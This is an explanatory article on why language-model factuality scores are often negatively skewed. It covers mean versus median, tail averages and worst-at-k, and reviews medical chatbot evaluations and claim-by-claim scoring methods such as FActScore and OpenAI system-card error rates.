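# Skewed factuality scores in language models: why the mean and the median differ, and what that means for reliability

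## How factuality is scored and what the mean, the median and the tail measure

Factuality is how closely a language model's text agrees with established facts or with a document the user supplied. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. To measure factuality, researchers usually ask the model a fixed set of questions, grade each answer, and combine the grades into one figure, most often an average. A question and the model's answer together are called an item, and the item's numerical grade is its factuality score.

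An average does not show how scores are spread around it. On many tests, most answers score at or near the top of the scale and a minority score far lower. Statisticians call this pattern negative skew and its low end the lower tail. The typical answer then scores higher than the average, and neither figure shows how bad the worst answers are. This matters for reliability, meaning how dependably the system behaves, because users receive answers one at a time. It also raises the question of whether unforeseeable failures matter more for trust than average accuracy does. Answering that question requires exact definitions, since "skew", "tail" and even "score" have several meanings in this field.

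### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results of this kind for a suite of four factuality tests from Google. One test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that a model must answer from memory. Each answer is a single fact, such as a person, a date or a place. A model's accuracy is its share of right answers, and the suite's headline figure is the mean of the model's accuracies on the four tests.

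A graded scale allows for answers that are partly right. In *BEATS*, Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay (2025) put 901 questions, most of them designed to probe for bias, to five models from 2024. Three of the five also served as judges and rated the factual accuracy of every answer from 1 to 10. The median rating was between 8 and 9, about 82% of answers scored 7 or more, and a few scored near 2. The ratings are negatively skewed, though the judges may have caused some of the skew. Ratings differed significantly from judge to judge, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that this may point to limits in using models to validate facts.

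The third kind of score suits long answers. A grader splits the answer into separate claims and computes the share that a source supports, so an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9. A related score measures what share of the necessary facts the answer includes. FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's suite for questions about images, starts from this second score. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge model counts how many the answer covers.

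The test then converts the share to a yes or no, with a threshold of one half. A yes also requires that the answer contain no contradiction. This step loses detail. In one published example, a model described a mural and covered all four essential facts, but gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. In another, a model gave the wrong genus for a butterfly, when the genus was all the user wanted to know. Both answers count as inaccurate and enter the average as 0.

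### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1. Eighty answers score 1.0, ten score 0.9 and ten score 0.2.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, which here is (80 + 9 + 2) / 100 = 0.91. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle scores when there is an even number of them. Here the 50th and 51st scores are both 1.0, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the ten worst answers fell from 0.2 to 0. As long as at least 51 of the 100 answers are perfect, the median is 1.0 regardless of how the others score.

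The standard deviation measures spread. With n scores x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

s = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

which comes to about 0.24 in the example. The ten answers at 0.2 contribute almost nine tenths of the sum of squares. Skewness uses cubes in place of squares, because a cube keeps its sign:

skewness = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)³ / s³

*Speaking Stata* (Cox, 2010) sets out these forms; some other authors use divisors slightly different from n. Each answer at 0.2 lies 0.71 below the mean, and its cube is about −0.36. Each perfect answer lies only 0.09 above, and its cube is less than 0.001. The bad answers therefore dominate the sum of cubes, and the skewness is about −2.6. That is large, since in practice skewness rarely goes beyond 2 or 3 in either direction (von Hippel, 2010, *Skewness*). Von Hippel's example of negative skew is an easy exam, on which most marks are close to 100% and the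 rest trail off below. Part of such a pattern is a ceiling effect, in which scores crowd at the top of a scale that cannot record anything better.

Skewness describes the shape of the score distribution, so readers need another number to tell how much is wrong. A model can improve while its skewness becomes more negative. If nine of the ten bad answers become perfect, for example, the mean rises to 0.98, but the skewness moves from −2.6 to about −8.1 because the one remaining failure stands out more. Cox gives the limit for n items as (n − 2) / √(n − 1), which is about 9.85 for 100 items. (His printed table has 9.94 because of an error in the code that produced it.) A test reaches this limit when 99 answers score the same and one differs, so the most negative skewness possible occurs when a model has a single failure.

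A second model that scores 0.91 on every item has the same mean as the first. Its median is also 0.91, its standard deviation is 0, and its skewness is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The first model has a higher median, but its worst answers are much worse. Which model to use depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs a fully correct answer gets one 80 times in 100 from the first model and never from the second, while someone who can repair small errors but not large ones should prefer the second.

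### Quantiles and the tail average

A quantile is the score below which a given share of the scores fall. The 15% quantile separates the lowest 15% from the rest, and the median is the 50% quantile. Banks long used a quantile of their possible losses, called Value at Risk, as their standard measure of risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that a quantile only marks where the worst losses begin and does not depend on how large those losses are. Two portfolios with the same Value at Risk can therefore carry very different risks.

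Their remedy was to average only a chosen share of the scores, starting from the lowest. The mean of the worst tenth of the 100 answers is 0.2, compared with 0.91 for the steady model. Analysts in finance reverse the sign so that losses are positive, and call this tail average expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two are the same quantity.

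The worst 15% show both the advantage over a quantile and a trap. They consist of the ten answers at 0.2 and five of the ten at 0.9, with a mean of about 0.43. The 15% quantile is 0.9. If the ten answers at 0.2 fell to 0, the quantile would still be 0.9, but the tail average would drop to 0.30. The trap is the shortcut of averaging every score at or below the quantile. That takes in all ten answers at 0.9, so it covers the worst 20% and gives 0.55. The full definition removes the surplus. For a share α with quantile q,

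tail average = (1/α) × [ E(X; X ≤ q) − q × (P(X ≤ q) − α) ]

where the first term adds up each score at or below q multiplied by its frequency, and P(X ≤ q) is the share of such scores. In the example this is (0.11 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.15, or 0.43 again.

Researchers have since applied the measure to language models. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, compares the safety of models mainly by their mean score over the worst 5% of prompts. It gives the level as 0.95 because it scores risk, so higher scores are worse. It uses the shortcut formula, which works well when scores rarely tie but can mislead when dozens of answers share a score.

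*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), a paper on estimating the tail average from fewer runs of a model, points out that a tail measure is sometimes redundant. If imperfect results are rarer than the share being averaged (α), the worst group contains all of them plus some perfect ones, and the tail average depends only on the mean. On a scale that ends at 1, it equals 1 − (1 − mean) / α. In the 100 answers, 20% are imperfect, so the average of the worst quarter is 1 − 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.64. Any other model with a mean of 0.91 and fewer than 25 imperfect answers out of 100 would get the same result. The tail average adds information only when α is smaller than the share of imperfect answers, but a smaller α leaves fewer answers to average and so increases sampling error.

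### When the mean is above the median

The scores of the 100 answers are negatively skewed, and their mean (0.91) is below their median (1.0). This fits the rule, taught in many textbooks, that the mean lies further toward the long tail than the median. Von Hippel (2005) showed in *Mean, Median, and Skew* that the rule often fails when scores can take only a few values, as is usual with graded answers.

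If 5 answers score 0, 50 score 0.8 and 45 score 1.0, the skewness is about −2.8, slightly more negative than before, yet the mean (0.85) is above the median (0.8). The 45 answers above the median are close to it but numerous enough to pull the mean above it. The 5 answers below are so far from the mean that their cubed deviations make the skewness negative. Von Hippel found the reverse in an American survey of how many adults live in each household. The long tail was on the right, but 38% of households were below the median and only 13% above it, and the mean was lower than the median.

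One of his later examples also applies to accuracy. If a model answers ten questions, each with a 9% chance of error, the number of errors has mean 0.9, median 1 and skewness +0.906. The number of right answers has mean 9.1, median 9 and skewness −0.906, so even an ordinary ten-question quiz breaks the rule.

Some statisticians define skewness as the mean minus the median, divided by the standard deviation, which makes the rule true by definition. Under this definition, the set of 5, 50 and 45 answers has positive skew (about +0.23), although its only outlying scores are at the bottom. A mean above the median is therefore no evidence that a lower tail is absent.

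The mean and the median of any set of scores differ by at most one standard deviation. Maruyama (2023) gives a short proof in *A sharper bound of the Hotelling-Solomons inequality*. The gap between the mean and the median is the size of the average signed distance of the scores from the median. It cannot exceed the average absolute distance from the median, because positive and negative distances can cancel in a signed average. The average absolute distance from the median cannot exceed the average absolute distance from the mean, because the median minimizes the average absolute distance to the scores. The average absolute distance from the mean is never larger than the standard deviation.

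Maruyama also shows that the gap for a finite set of scores is always a little below the limit. For 100 items the gap is at most 0.98 standard deviations. A set of 49 wrong answers and 51 right ones reaches that maximum, with a mean of 0.51, a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.50. Readers can also use the bound to estimate spread from published results. If a paper reports only a mean of 0.91 and a median of 1.0, the standard deviation must be at least 0.09.

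### Why right-or-wrong scores have no shape of their own

If every score is 0 or 1, the accuracy p determines the whole distribution, because a share p of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the skewness is (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)). The median is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. The tail average is 0 if wrong answers fill the chosen share, and otherwise it is the linear function of the mean given earlier.

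| Scores of 100 answers | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Skewness | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at 1.0, 10 at 0.9, 10 at 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.24 | −2.6 | 0.20 |
| All at 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | undefined | 0.91 |
| 91 right, 9 wrong | 0.91 | 1 | 0.29 | −2.9 | 0.10 |
| 5 at 0, 50 at 0.8, 45 at 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.22 | −2.8 | 0.40 |

The third row is the only one where a reader could work out every other entry from the mean. Calling the scores on a right-or-wrong test "negatively skewed" only means that the model got more than half the questions right.

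The shape of the score distribution becomes informative when graders give partial marks, or when researchers put the same question to the model repeatedly or in different words. Two models might each get about 91 of 100 questions right on a single run, even though one always answers the same 91 correctly and fails the other nine, while the other has a 91% chance of success on every question. The difference shows only when the questions are repeated. After ten runs, the first model has ten correct answers on 91 questions and none on the other nine. The second has ten correct answers on about 39 questions, nine on about as many, and fewer than six on hardly any. Repetition estimates the success probability, which is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly and can take any value between 0 and 1, unlike the score from a single run.

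### Long-tail knowledge and heavy tails

Long-tail knowledge means facts that appear rarely in a model's training text. It is different from the lower tail, which is the low end of the score distribution. Models tend to do worse on obscure subjects, so questions about them may fall in the lower tail, but a low score can also come from a misread question or a grader's mistake.

The mean can also be higher than the median. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics among those that interest many users, because popular topics are easier, and then kept only questions that were hard for a set of open-source models. In their results of December 2025, nine of the fifteen models scored below 50%, so for those nine the median score is 0 and the skew is positive. Because the test covers rare knowledge, these models failed most of the questions, and their correct answers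 form an upper tail instead of a lower one.

Factuality scores rarely meet the strict definition of "heavy-tailed". In extreme value theory, the tail index describes how quickly results thin out towards the extreme. If the index is above zero, the tail is heavy, meaning that results thin out so slowly that very distant values keep turning up. If it is zero, they thin out exponentially, and if it is below zero, the tail stops at a fixed limit. A score between 0 and 1 has such a limit, since no answer can score less than 0. People who call such scores heavy-tailed generally mean that there are more bad answers than they expected.

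A tail index fitted to scores on a bounded scale can be badly wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, collected 30,000 text completions from each of four models and scored them with a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The worst 5% of scores gave tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate a very heavy tail, but the fitted curve failed a standard test of fit for three of the four models. Clearly toxic texts had piled up near the maximum score of 1. For example, a violent threat from a piece of fiction and a football fan's rant received nearly identical scores.

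Zhou then transformed the scores with log(s / (1 − s)), which removes the limits at 0 and 1, and refitted the curve to the worst 1%. The indices now lay between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light, and the curve passed the test for all four models. The tail index also failed to distinguish models that matched in mean and tail average, but only one of the six pairs matched closely enough to test this.

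## Physicians' grades of chatbot answers

*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of graded chatbot answers from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Thirty-three physicians from 17 specialties wrote questions in their own fields that had clear answers in medical guidelines. One researcher put the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The physicians graded the answers to their own questions from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct), with 3 meaning about equally right and wrong. This produced 180 graded answers. Two senior authors wrote another 104 questions, 44 on melanoma and cancer immunotherapy and 60 on common conditions. They graded those answers themselves, which brought the total to 284.

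The median grade for all 284 answers was 5.5, the mean was 4.8 and the standard deviation was 1.6. The 180 answers from the many specialties had the lowest grades, with a median of 5.0 and a mean of 4.4. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the medians exceeded the means because ChatGPT was sometimes "spectacularly and surprisingly wrong".

The published counts allow a check on that explanation. Of the 180 answers, 71 (39.4%) got a 6, 33 got a 5, and 36 got a 2 or lower, including 15 (8.3% of the total) that were completely incorrect. The other 40 fell in between. Measured from the median of 5, the 71 top answers add one point each, or 71 points. The 15 completely incorrect answers take away 60, the 21 answers graded 2 take away 63, and the 40 in between take away about 56, judging by the published mean. The net loss is 108 points over 180 answers, which puts the mean 0.6 below the median. Completely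 incorrect answers therefore account for only about a third of the points lost below the median, and mostly wrong and half-right answers account for the rest.

The same counts imply a mild skewness of about −0.7 and a mean of about 1.2 for the worst tenth of answers. Goodman and colleagues give the lower quartile (the 25th percentile) of the 180 scores as 1.0, which must be a mistake. It would require about 45 completely incorrect answers, and there were only 15. Since 36 answers scored 2 or lower, the 45th from the bottom falls in the middle group. The quartile was probably 3, which the same table gives for both the yes-or-no questions and the open questions.

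A grade of 1 also does not mean that an answer was dangerous, because the scale measures correctness, and severity would have to be graded separately. ChatGPT got a 1 for placing a melanoma in stage IA when the correct stage was IB, but a 3 for a list of oral antibiotics that included drugs not available by mouth and left out one of the most important ones.

### Difficulty ratings and low grades

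The physicians had also labelled each question easy, medium or hard, but grades in the 180-question set differed little between these groups. The mean grade was 4.6 for easy questions, 4.3 for medium and 4.2 for hard, a spread that chance could easily produce, and the median was 5.0 for all three. These results give users little basis for judging from a question's difficulty when to be careful.

Hard questions accounted for 15 of the 36 answers that scored 2 or lower. With a third of the questions in each difficulty category, about 12 would be expected if difficulty had no effect. A user who avoided the hard questions would have lost a third of ChatGPT's answers and still received 21 of the 36 low-scoring ones. Across all 284 questions, scores on the yes-or-no type differed significantly by difficulty, but medium questions, not hard ones, scored lowest (4.6 versus 4.8).

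The difficulty labels are weak evidence that the failures were unforeseeable. They recorded how hard a question seemed to a specialist, and nobody asked the physicians to predict which answers ChatGPT would get wrong.

### Asking the same questions again

Goodman and colleagues asked ChatGPT 34 of the 36 low-scoring questions again 8 to 17 days later. The median grade rose from 2.0 to 4.0 and the mean from 1.6 to 3.9. Twenty-six answers improved, seven stayed the same and one got worse. One answer, which was graded 1, recommended at least a year of treatment with two anti-clotting drugs after a certain kind of stroke. Eleven days later, ChatGPT recommended at least 90 days, and that answer was graded 6.

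The researchers suggested that updates and user feedback had improved the model, but the grades could also have risen without any improvement. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Questions selected for their low scores include many that happened to get a bad answer the first time, so their scores tend to move back toward the average on a second run, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

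A simple linear formula shows how large the effect could be. If m is the mean of all the scores and r is the correlation between first and second runs, then for an unchanged model

expected second score = m + r × (first score − m)

Here m is 4.4 and the first scores averaged 1.6. The second scores would also average 1.6 if r were 1, and 4.4 if r were 0. The physicians' second scores actually averaged 3.9. A correlation of about 0.18 would produce that whole rise with no change in the model, but this is very low, since the first answer's grade would barely predict the second's. With r at 0.5, the formula gives 3.0, which would leave 0.9 points for real improvement.

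Nobody knows what r was, because Goodman and colleagues did not repeat the other 144 questions. Some of the good answers to those questions may have turned bad in the same two weeks. The researchers also noted that the melanoma and common-condition sets, which they scored later, had higher grades, but those sets had different questions and graders.

Repeating the complete set of questions avoids the problem. Ninety days after the first round, the two senior authors put all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions to ChatGPT running on GPT-4. The mean score rose from 5.2 to 5.7, which is much better evidence of progress between versions. The median stayed at 6.0, the highest possible score.

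A more recent study repeated every question after a similar interval. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. The share of clinically acceptable answers fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, from 81.3% to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 74.0% to 72.0% for Grok 4.1. Asking every question again therefore did not raise the averages, but individual answers did change. Depending on the chatbot, 6% to 15% of the pairs of answers differed enough to affect what a patient might do, and in nine of the 450 pairs the two answers contradicted each other outright.

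### The worst of ten answers

Repeating a question more times lets researchers measure how bad the answers to it get. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers from each of six models to each of 60 clinical cases and scored every answer from 0 to 1. They then calculated "worst at k", which is the lowest of k scores picked at random from a case's ten, averaged over the 60 cases.

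Worst at k is the ordinary mean when k = 1 and the average of each case's lowest score when k = 10. Suppose nine answers to a case score 1.0 and one scores 0.2. Worst at 1 is 0.92. A random five of the ten answers include the bad one half the time, so worst at 5 is 0.6, and worst at 10 is 0.2.

Worst at k is the lowest score among k answers to the same question, while the tail average covers the lowest scores across different questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a low worst at 10, but its score does not fall as k grows. The size of the fall is therefore a better measure of instability than the final value. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two thirds of their scores between k = 1 and k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 at small k to about 0.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but it also had by far the lowest scores on the full test of 2,069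 questions, so its result reflects poor answers in general. These were the models of mid-2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

MedGPT, a medical model, had the best result, losing about a third of its score and staying ahead at every k. Nine of the paper's authors work for its maker, the Beijing company Medlinker, including the first author and four of the six people who ran the experiments. Wang and colleagues disclose this, and 32 specialist physicians developed the questions and scoring standards, but researchers without a stake in MedGPT still need to confirm its lead.

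DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. Any randomness in its grading would also lower worst at k, because the lowest of ten noisy grades is likely to be one that the grader set too low. Some of the decline that Wang and colleagues attribute to unstable answers may therefore come from inconsistent grading.

### Equal medians in 2026

By 2026, chatbots answered routine patient questions so well that median grades often did not distinguish them. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 15 questions about rectal prolapse, a condition in which the rectum slips down and may protrude from the body. Two colorectal specialists graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them. All five chatbots had a median of 5.00, but DeepSeek gave fully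 accurate answers to only 10 of the 15 questions (66.7%), while the other four did so for 14 or 15 (93% to 100%).

This lower tail was very short. The specialists found no substantive factual errors, so every imperfect answer scored 4, and DeepSeek's mean works out to 4.67. They also found no harmful advice. But on the ten questions where an omission could affect a patient's care, five of DeepSeek's answers and one of Gemini's left out critical information. All 15 of Gemini's answers had scored as fully accurate, so an answer could get a perfect accuracy grade and still omit something important. With ten questions per chatbot, none of the pairwise differences in omissions was statistically significant.

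*First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a larger test of 24 AI systems on 1,100 tasks based on consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. Following the systems' recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions again dominated, making up more than 80% of the severe errors. A score based only on whether the statements in an answer are true would miss most of these errors.

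A lower tail can also come from pooling the scores of different models. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, had an obstetrician grade 100 answers about high blood pressure in pregnancy, 20 from each of five models. The obstetrician found factual inaccuracies in 19 answers but judged none of them harmful. Eighteen of the 19 came from one Chinese model, Wenxin Yiyan. The pooled scores don't show that a user could have avoided nearly all of these answers by choosing another model. Three of the other models had a median of 4.00 and means of 4.00, 4.10 and 4.15, so none of the three had a mean below its median.

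A third of Xiao and colleagues' 150 questions described situations that called for emergency care, whereas neither of the patient-education studies above concentrated on urgent cases. Respiratory physicians scored the safety of each answer from 0 (clear potential for serious harm) to 3 (safe). They separately recorded major safety errors, such as false reassurance or advice that could delay urgent treatment. The table shows the first round of answers, with means calculated from the published counts.

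| Chatbot | Median safety score | Mean | Mean of worst tenth | Major safety errors in 150 answers | Of these, on the 50 high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 3 | 2.79 | 1.60 | 5 (3.3%) | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 2.65 | 1.13 | 9 (6.0%) | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3 | 2.48 | 0.73 | 15 (10.0%) | 11 |

The medians are identical and the means differ modestly, but the worst answers differ a great deal. Grok 4.1 made three times as many major safety errors as ChatGPT-5.5.

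Of the 29 major errors, 22 were in answers to high-risk questions. The physicians had assigned the risk levels before any chatbot answered, and those levels predicted major errors much better than difficulty had predicted low grades at Vanderbilt. This is partly true by definition, since a wrong answer can do more harm when a patient needs an ambulance. The risk levels may also be of limited help to patients, who often ask because they do not know whether their symptoms are dangerous.

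Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions as a stress test, so their overall error rates do not apply to everyday use. If only one question in twenty were high-risk, for example, Grok 4.1's rate of major errors would be about 5% instead of 10%.

### Emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose functions include advice on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

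Half of the cases had a single correct level, and on these ChatGPT Health was right about 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.0% when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 48.4% in emergencies and 35.2% when the patient could stay at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system leaned toward the middle of the scale, which would lead it to overstate the urgency for patients who could stay at home and understate it in emergencies.

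The second kind of error, under-triage, is the more dangerous one. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of the 128 answers under-triaged the emergency. Pooling the two tests would lower the rate to 17%. The 52% result is strong evidence of a problem with particular emergencies, but it is not a failure rate for emergencies in general.

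The test's format also matters. According to Pulse, a British publication for general practitioners, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection on six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On the same two illnesses, the models under-triaged in 17% of their answers with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages by choosing one letter, it was 21%.

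The free-text answers that counted as under-triage typically told the patient to get care the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two AI judges, which had to assign this advice to one of the four levels, put it in the 24-to-48-hour category. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. These findings cast doubt on the 52% figure, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health triages safely, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it. They also do not show how much of the difference came from the scoring, since the models wrote new answers for each format and may have changed their advice.

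Another failure in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is more directly relevant to whether users can foresee errors. In one case, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. A tester can see that the pattern is completely regular by comparing the two sets, but a user sees only one answer and has no reason to expect normal laboratory results to remove the banner.

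The chatbots' own statements of confidence may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that under-triaged a psychiatric emergency came with a high confidence rating, but so did 95.6% of all rated answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 errors would still have high ratings about one time in three.

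## Long answers checked claim by claim

The Vanderbilt physicians gave each answer a single grade, which is hard to do fairly when an answer runs to several paragraphs and mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) instead graded each statement separately in *FACTSCORE*, and later claim-by-claim scores build on their method.

"FActScore: Fine-grained Atomic Evaluation of Factual Precision in Long Form Text Generation" tested three systems on writing biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 on average. Other annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore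 is the average over the biographies it did not decline to write. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%.

Checking whole sentences would have taken less work, but 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score gives every fact the same weight, so it does not reflect how serious each error is.

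Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's FActScore with an error below 2%. That score is an average, so errors in scoring individual biographies can cancel out, and the biographies with the lowest automatic scores may not be the worst.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. A model can get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so later methods also reward the number of correct claims. These methods also split answers into claims differently, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains. SAFE (2024) rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense on its own, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, reads the neighbouring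 sentences for context, and checks each claim against web search results.

If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / T

recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Amatya and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers, which was 20 for biographies. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

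| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 18 supported | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 claims, 24 supported | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 claims, both supported | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The answer with 16 unsupported claims has an F1@K four times as high as the one with none. A low F1@K can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or just that it is short. Anyone looking for the most misleading answers needs precision or the number of unsupported claims.

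### Rare subjects and late facts

In the study by Min and colleagues, precision depended heavily on how well known the person was. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. PerplexityAI uses search, but its precision still fell by half. Answers about rarely mentioned people therefore produce a lower tail in the scores.

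Precision was also lower in the later parts of a biography for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies usually begin with facts like nationality and profession, which training texts mention often, and because an early mistake can lead to further ones.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, studied how a fact's position in an answer affects accuracy, under tighter control. They used five factual questions on each of 600 topics and put them to 16 small open models, once separately and once combined into a single long query. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this drop may come from the order of the questions, if the AI model that drafted them tended to start with the best-known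 facts. Most of the errors in long answers also occurred when the questions were asked separately, so the long format was not the main cause of error.

Right and wrong facts also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the models got the next one right 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones only 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, with each error making the next more likely. But the runs alone do not show this, because half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and that mixture could produce the same runs. If a model got 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, with no fact influencing the next, it would be right about 60% of the time after four correct facts and 24% after three wrong ones, close to the observed rates.

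### Twenty claims with a 1% error rate

When errors cluster, fewer answers contain errors, but each of those answers has more of them, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose every answer has 20 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, an average of 0.2 errors per answer. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer has no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, so about 18% of answers contain at least one error, and most of those contain only one. If the errors come in groups of five, they affect 0.2 / 5 = 4% of answers, and a quarter of the claims in each of those answers are wrong.

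| How the errors fall | Answers with an error | Errors per affected answer | Mean precision | Mean precision of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18.2% | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| In groups of five | 4% | 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| All 20 claims at once | 1% | 20 | 0.99 | 0 |

Median precision is 1.0 in all three cases, so readers need both the share of wrong claims and the share of answers that contain a wrong claim to tell them apart.

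OpenAI has published both rates in some of its system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers four models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of answers had at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%.

The chart also gives the number of correct claims per answer, which implies that o3 made about 8.8 claims in a typical answer. If errors were independent, about 70% of its answers would contain at least one. The answer-level rate of 22% is lower, but it counts only major errors. The chart doesn't show whether the gap comes from strong clustering or from most errors being minor. If about a fifth of o3's wrong claims were major, independent errors would also produce a rate of 22%.

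OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, avoids this ambiguity because its answer-level rate counts any factual error. OpenAI measured both rates on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Those of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes set and about 30% lower on the others.

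Reducing the rate of wrong claims does not necessarily reduce the share of answers with an error by the same percentage. If each answer has 20 independent claims, lowering the claim error rate from 5% to 2% is a 60% reduction, but the share of answers with an error falls from 64% to 33%, a 48% reduction. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the next month, includes an answer-level rate and a measure of how often the model repeats errors that users had flagged, but no claim-level rate.

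Rates from different cards are also hard to compare. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. If those figures are right, the share of wrong claims was a quarter of that in the earlier chart, but the share of affected answers was higher.

### Pooling claims and averaging answers

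OpenAI's claim-level rate pools the claims from all answers, so longer answers count for more. FActScore scores each answer separately and then averages the scores, giving every answer equal weight. The results can differ a lot. Suppose nine answers have 10 claims each, all correct, and a tenth has 110 claims, of which 55 are correct. Pooling gives 145 correct claims out of 200, or 72.5%. Averaging gives (9 × 1.0 + 0.5) / 10, or 95%.

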